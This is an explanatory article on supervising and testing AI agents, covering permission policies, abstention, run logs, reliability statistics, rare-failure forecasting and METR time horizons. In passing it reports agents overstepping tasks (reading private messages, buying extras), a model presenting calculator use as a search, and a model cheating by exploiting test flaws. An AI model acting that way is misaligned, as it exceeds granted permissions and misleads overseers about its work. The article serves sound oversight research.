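When no program can judge an action, the only option left is to ask a person. Yan (2026) compared three ways of asking in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day with 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

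Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others saw only the actions a model had flagged for review, which included all seven oversteps. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model selects what to ask | User's own rules |
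|---|---|---|---|
| Oversteps blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Oversteps approved when the user was asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of oversteps they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than with model-selected prompts, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time, because people also had to write them.

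Most participants put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went through. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private data. Every private-data action in the test was an overstep, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any acceptable action, but participants couldn't have known this in advance.

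Asking people to approve every action was not very safe either, since they let through two oversteps in five. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people in every group allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight, and an action the user knowingly approves is arguably no longer an overstep. The comparison is also limited because no real money or data was at stake and the groups differed in more than who wrote the rules. Still, participants reported a similar sense of control in all three groups, so feeling in control was a poor sign of how well they were protected.

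Rules written in everyday language have to be translated into tool permissions, and that step can vary too. Yan built a classifier from a Claude model and tested it separately. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. When it classified ten ambiguous tools ten times each, its label for what the tool does changed between runs for five of them. A company can avoid this by having a person label its tools once and storing the result.

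### Stopping when unsure

An agent can also hand a case to a person when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. This lowers the error rate on the cases it keeps only if it tends to hand over the ones it would get wrong. Suppose an agent would get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and passes 200 to staff. If it picks them at random, about 40 errors remain among the other 800, so the error rate is still about 5%. If the 200 include 40 of the errors, the rate falls to 1.25%.

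The model's own confidence is an unreliable signal. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded agents' confidence at points along runs of up to 50 steps. These confidence scores did not consistently predict the outcome better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining the scores from all points also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

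Accurate confidence estimates for single steps aren't enough to predict how often a whole run succeeds, because that also depends on whether the errors occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at each of two steps and reports 90% confidence in each. If both errors always occur in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed, but if they always occur in different runs, only 80% do.

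Tying the handover to facts that ordinary software can check is safer. The airline could require a handover when the booking is missing, when the search returns two refund policies with different dates, or when the amount is above €500. Mandl and colleagues also recommend giving the agent an explicit way to stop and request review, because an agent that has to produce a result may guess. In Anthropic's re-runs of its security incidents, a model with permission to give up did so every time. An agent can also hand over too often, as Opus 4.6 did in the retail tasks, so the operator has to monitor how many easy cases it hands over. These measures don't help when the agent is confidently mistaken and nothing about the case looks unusual.

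### Recording a run so that someone can reconstruct it

A log can't prevent the first error, but without one the operator may never find out what caused it. Mandl and colleagues define the record of a run as

$$R = (s^-,\ \tau,\ g,\ s^+)$$

where $s^-$ is the approved state before the run, $\tau$ is the trajectory, $g$ holds the results of the checks and $s^+$ is the state that took effect. The record also includes the prompt, the model version, the settings, the tool permissions and the conditions for acceptance. For the refund, an auditor could see which policy the agent retrieved, what the booking record contained at that moment and why the program approved the payment. Rejected proposals belong in the log too, because they show what the agent would have done without the check.

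The harness should write this record itself, because a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what it did. It should store the documents, not just links to them, because the originals may change or disappear. It should also keep the model's original output, not just a standardised version like Dhage's plans.

An investigator can reconstruct what an agent did without getting the model to generate the same tokens again. But an investigator who re-runs the agent from a chosen step, as Anthropic did, has to use stored or simulated tool results, or the replay could issue the same refund again.

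### When a permitted action is wrong

In the earlier example of two runs that diverged, one issued a €180 voucher instead of a €240 refund because its search returned the wrong rules. That mistake could still happen with every measure described here in place.

| Measure | Why it may miss the voucher |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | All the samples use the same document |
| Schema | €180 is a valid amount, and the booking number is real |
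| Fixed procedure | The agent looks up the booking, finds a policy and acts, in the right order |
| Verified plan | The policy permits vouchers, and the amount comes from the booking |
| Human approval | "Issue €180 voucher" looks like a routine request |
| Abstention | Everything in the context supports the decision |
| Log | It shows the error only if somebody looks |

The airline can close this gap by also making the voucher tool refuse any booking on a flight the airline cancelled. This works because the flight's status comes from a source that does not depend on the agent's search. But somebody has to realise that the condition is needed, often because a customer has complained. The airline can limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes by capping each payment and the daily total, and by leaving the case open for a few days so that the customer can object.

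## How much testing would show that an agent can be trusted with an action?

If an airline's refund agent handles 300 test claims without a mistake, that is strong evidence that it fails less often than one time in ten. But an agent that fails one time in 10,000 would probably pass the same test, and it would still make about 100 mistakes in a million claims.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can ask how high $p$ could be before such a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less:

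$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.32 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $9,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $96,000 |
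| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $960 million |

The price per run is the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 in the Soteria tests. It excludes the cost of checking each result, which would probably be higher.

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass the 300-run test less than 5% of the time, not that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. If the agent fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 474 runs to support the same claim. If the developer then fixes the fault, the changed agent needs a new test.

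The runs also have to be independent. A tester who runs 30 claims ten times each has 300 results, but agents often pass or fail the same task every time. If each claim gave the same result all ten times, the test would contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 10%. The bound also rises if the checker misses failures, and it doubles if the checker detects only half of them.

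### Rare failures at scale

An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions on average will fail about 100 times in a million. It would still complete a 300-run test without a failure 97% of the time, and a 10,000-run test 37% of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this multiplication as a first approximation and notes that the answer depends on what counts as a failure. It compares three definitions: harmful output only; harmful output or any failure to refuse; and harmful output, any failure to refuse, or gibberish.

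A single test can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling reveals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

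### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, used them to predict what would happen with many more queries. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would produce the unwanted output, even if it usually gave a safe one. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they found that roughly

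$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They fit $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ of producing the unwanted output, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. As $n$ grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the unwanted output about 1.7% of the time.

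Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that any answer would contain a particular harmful text, and these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond what they checked.

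Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume the risk will keep following the fitted curve and the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast how likely each of eleven models was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all of them.

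A better curve can't solve this if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the models to make their riskiest responses easier to forecast. The fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated maze with traps.

Angell and colleagues make failures more common and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

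$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model writes harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version writes about 50 harmful answers. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

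In Angell and colleagues' tests, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting for the same accuracy. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuned models. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

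OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response, and had the new model write another. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses to predict the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

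The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. That model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and read-only network services. A judge model that saw one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Even a realistic simulation of one million conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in ten million.

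### Why a clean record goes out of date

The rule of three applies only if future runs resemble the tests. Suppose an agent fails on one ordinary claim in 100,000. The airline then adds a partner's refund rules to its index. The new rules affect 1% of claims, and the agent gets a tenth of those claims wrong. Its overall failure rate rises to about one in 1,000, although the model and its instructions haven't changed.

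Changes to live web pages can have the same effect without any action by the airline.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for inputs that make the agent fail. In the browser tests described earlier, attackers succeeded far more often when they could revise their text than with the original attacks. The failure rate on randomly chosen claims does not predict the rate on claims written to cause a failure.

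Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise operators to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. An airline that tests 1,000 claims a day needs 300 days to support an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate, and its vendor may well release a new model before the testing is finished.

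An operator can slow this loss of evidence by staying on a dated model version, and can also introduce changes gradually and keep checking a random sample of live cases. Even a stable product needs these checks. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of that variation.

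### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR's time horizons show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by how long a task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

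METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably the 50% horizon, which METR usually puts first.

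The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), puts its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from early 2026.

A simple curve of the kind METR uses shows what this gap implies at higher levels of success. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

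$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

GPT-5's two figures give a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The last column applies the same curve to a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 40 h |
| 80% | 25 min | about 7 h |
| 99% | about 30 s | about 9 min |

The 99% row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its earlier suite had somewhat over 100 tasks, and by the rule of three, even 100 independent successes would only support a failure rate below 3%.

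Figures for long tasks have been uncertain too. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The November update added longer tasks. METR (2026) also reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

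A model's success rate on a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of such tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's standard tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. Work inside a company is less clearly defined. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs models on servers. Naam uses such company data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools,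 about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models came close to the required standard.

A week-long horizon does not by itself show that an agent can be trusted to issue refunds, even though a refund takes a person only a few minutes. The horizon counts all failures the same, whether the agent stops with an error message or pays the wrong customer.

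### Three uses of the same agent

An operator can take the severity of failures into account by comparing expected losses. If an agent saves an amount $B$ on each task and a failure costs $L$ on average, using it is worthwhile when

$$pL < B, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B}{L}$$

By the rule of three, the operator needs about $3L/B$ clean runs to support that claim.

Suppose an airline considers one agent for three jobs. In the first, the agent drafts letters that an employee reads before sending. The employee catches 90% of the mistakes and spends €1 of working time on each, while a missed mistake costs €20. The average cost of a mistake is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = €2.90. In the second, the agent changes seat bookings, which staff can reverse. They catch 80% of the mistakes in time at a cost of €5 each, and the others cost €50 each, for an average of €14. In the third, the agent makes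 payments that the airline can't recover, and each mistake costs €500.

| Use | Saving per task | Average cost of a failure | Expected loss at a 1% failure rate | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letter | €1 | €2.90 | €0.03 | 34% | 9 |
| Seat change | €2 | €14 | €0.14 | 14% | 21 |
| Payment | €2 | €500 | €5.00 | 0.4% | 750 |

At a failure rate of 1%, the agent is clearly worth using for letters and seat changes, but it loses an average of €3 per payment. Human approval would bring the risk of a payment closer to that of a letter, provided the person actually checks the payment.

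The averages leave out rare disasters. A €1 million error in one payment out of 100,000 would add €10 to the expected loss on each payment. To show that such errors cost less on average than the €2 saving, the airline would need 1.5 million clean runs. A €1,000 limit in the payment software would block any single payment of that size without that testing. An average is also a poor guide if one loss could bankrupt the company, or if the harm falls on someone who gets none of the savings.

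### Do targets from aviation and industry fit?

Safety engineers set much stricter targets for the worst failures. The US aviation target is one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and supporting it by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. A single agent would have to run for more than 340,000 years, and 10,000 agents in parallel for 34 years. Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, a very strict level in industrial safety, which would take 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure to support.

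Aircraft makers can't test for that long either. They test individual parts, analyze how those parts can fail, and add backups. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 10,000 uses, both fail at once in one use out of 100 million.

An airline could try to copy this by having a second agent check the first, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. If each agent fails once in 10,000 cases and the second repeats one in ten of the first's mistakes, a mistake gets past both once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often as if they failed independently. A payment rule in ordinary software is a better backup because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the customer's letter.

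A failure rate per payment or per deletion is more informative than a rate per hour, because an hour of an agent's work may contain three tool calls or 3,000. Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim needs a description of the operating conditions. An aircraft's designers can specify the temperatures and turbulence it must withstand, but a general agent may encounter any website or request.

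One advantage agents have over aircraft is that a popular product can complete millions of runs in a short time. These runs are evidence of reliability only if someone would notice the failures, and they may not apply to the agent after its next update.

Aviation sets different limits for failures with different consequences, and this practice suits agents better than its best-known target of one in a billion, which would be pointless for draft letters. For the refund agent, the airline might accept a wrong amount in one payment out of 250, the limit in the example above, and test this with about 750 varied claims. For payments to a stranger's account, it might want a limit as strict as the industrial one. The airline probably couldn't test the model enough to demonstrate this before the next update, but it can enforce the limit with a payment check that accepts only the original card.
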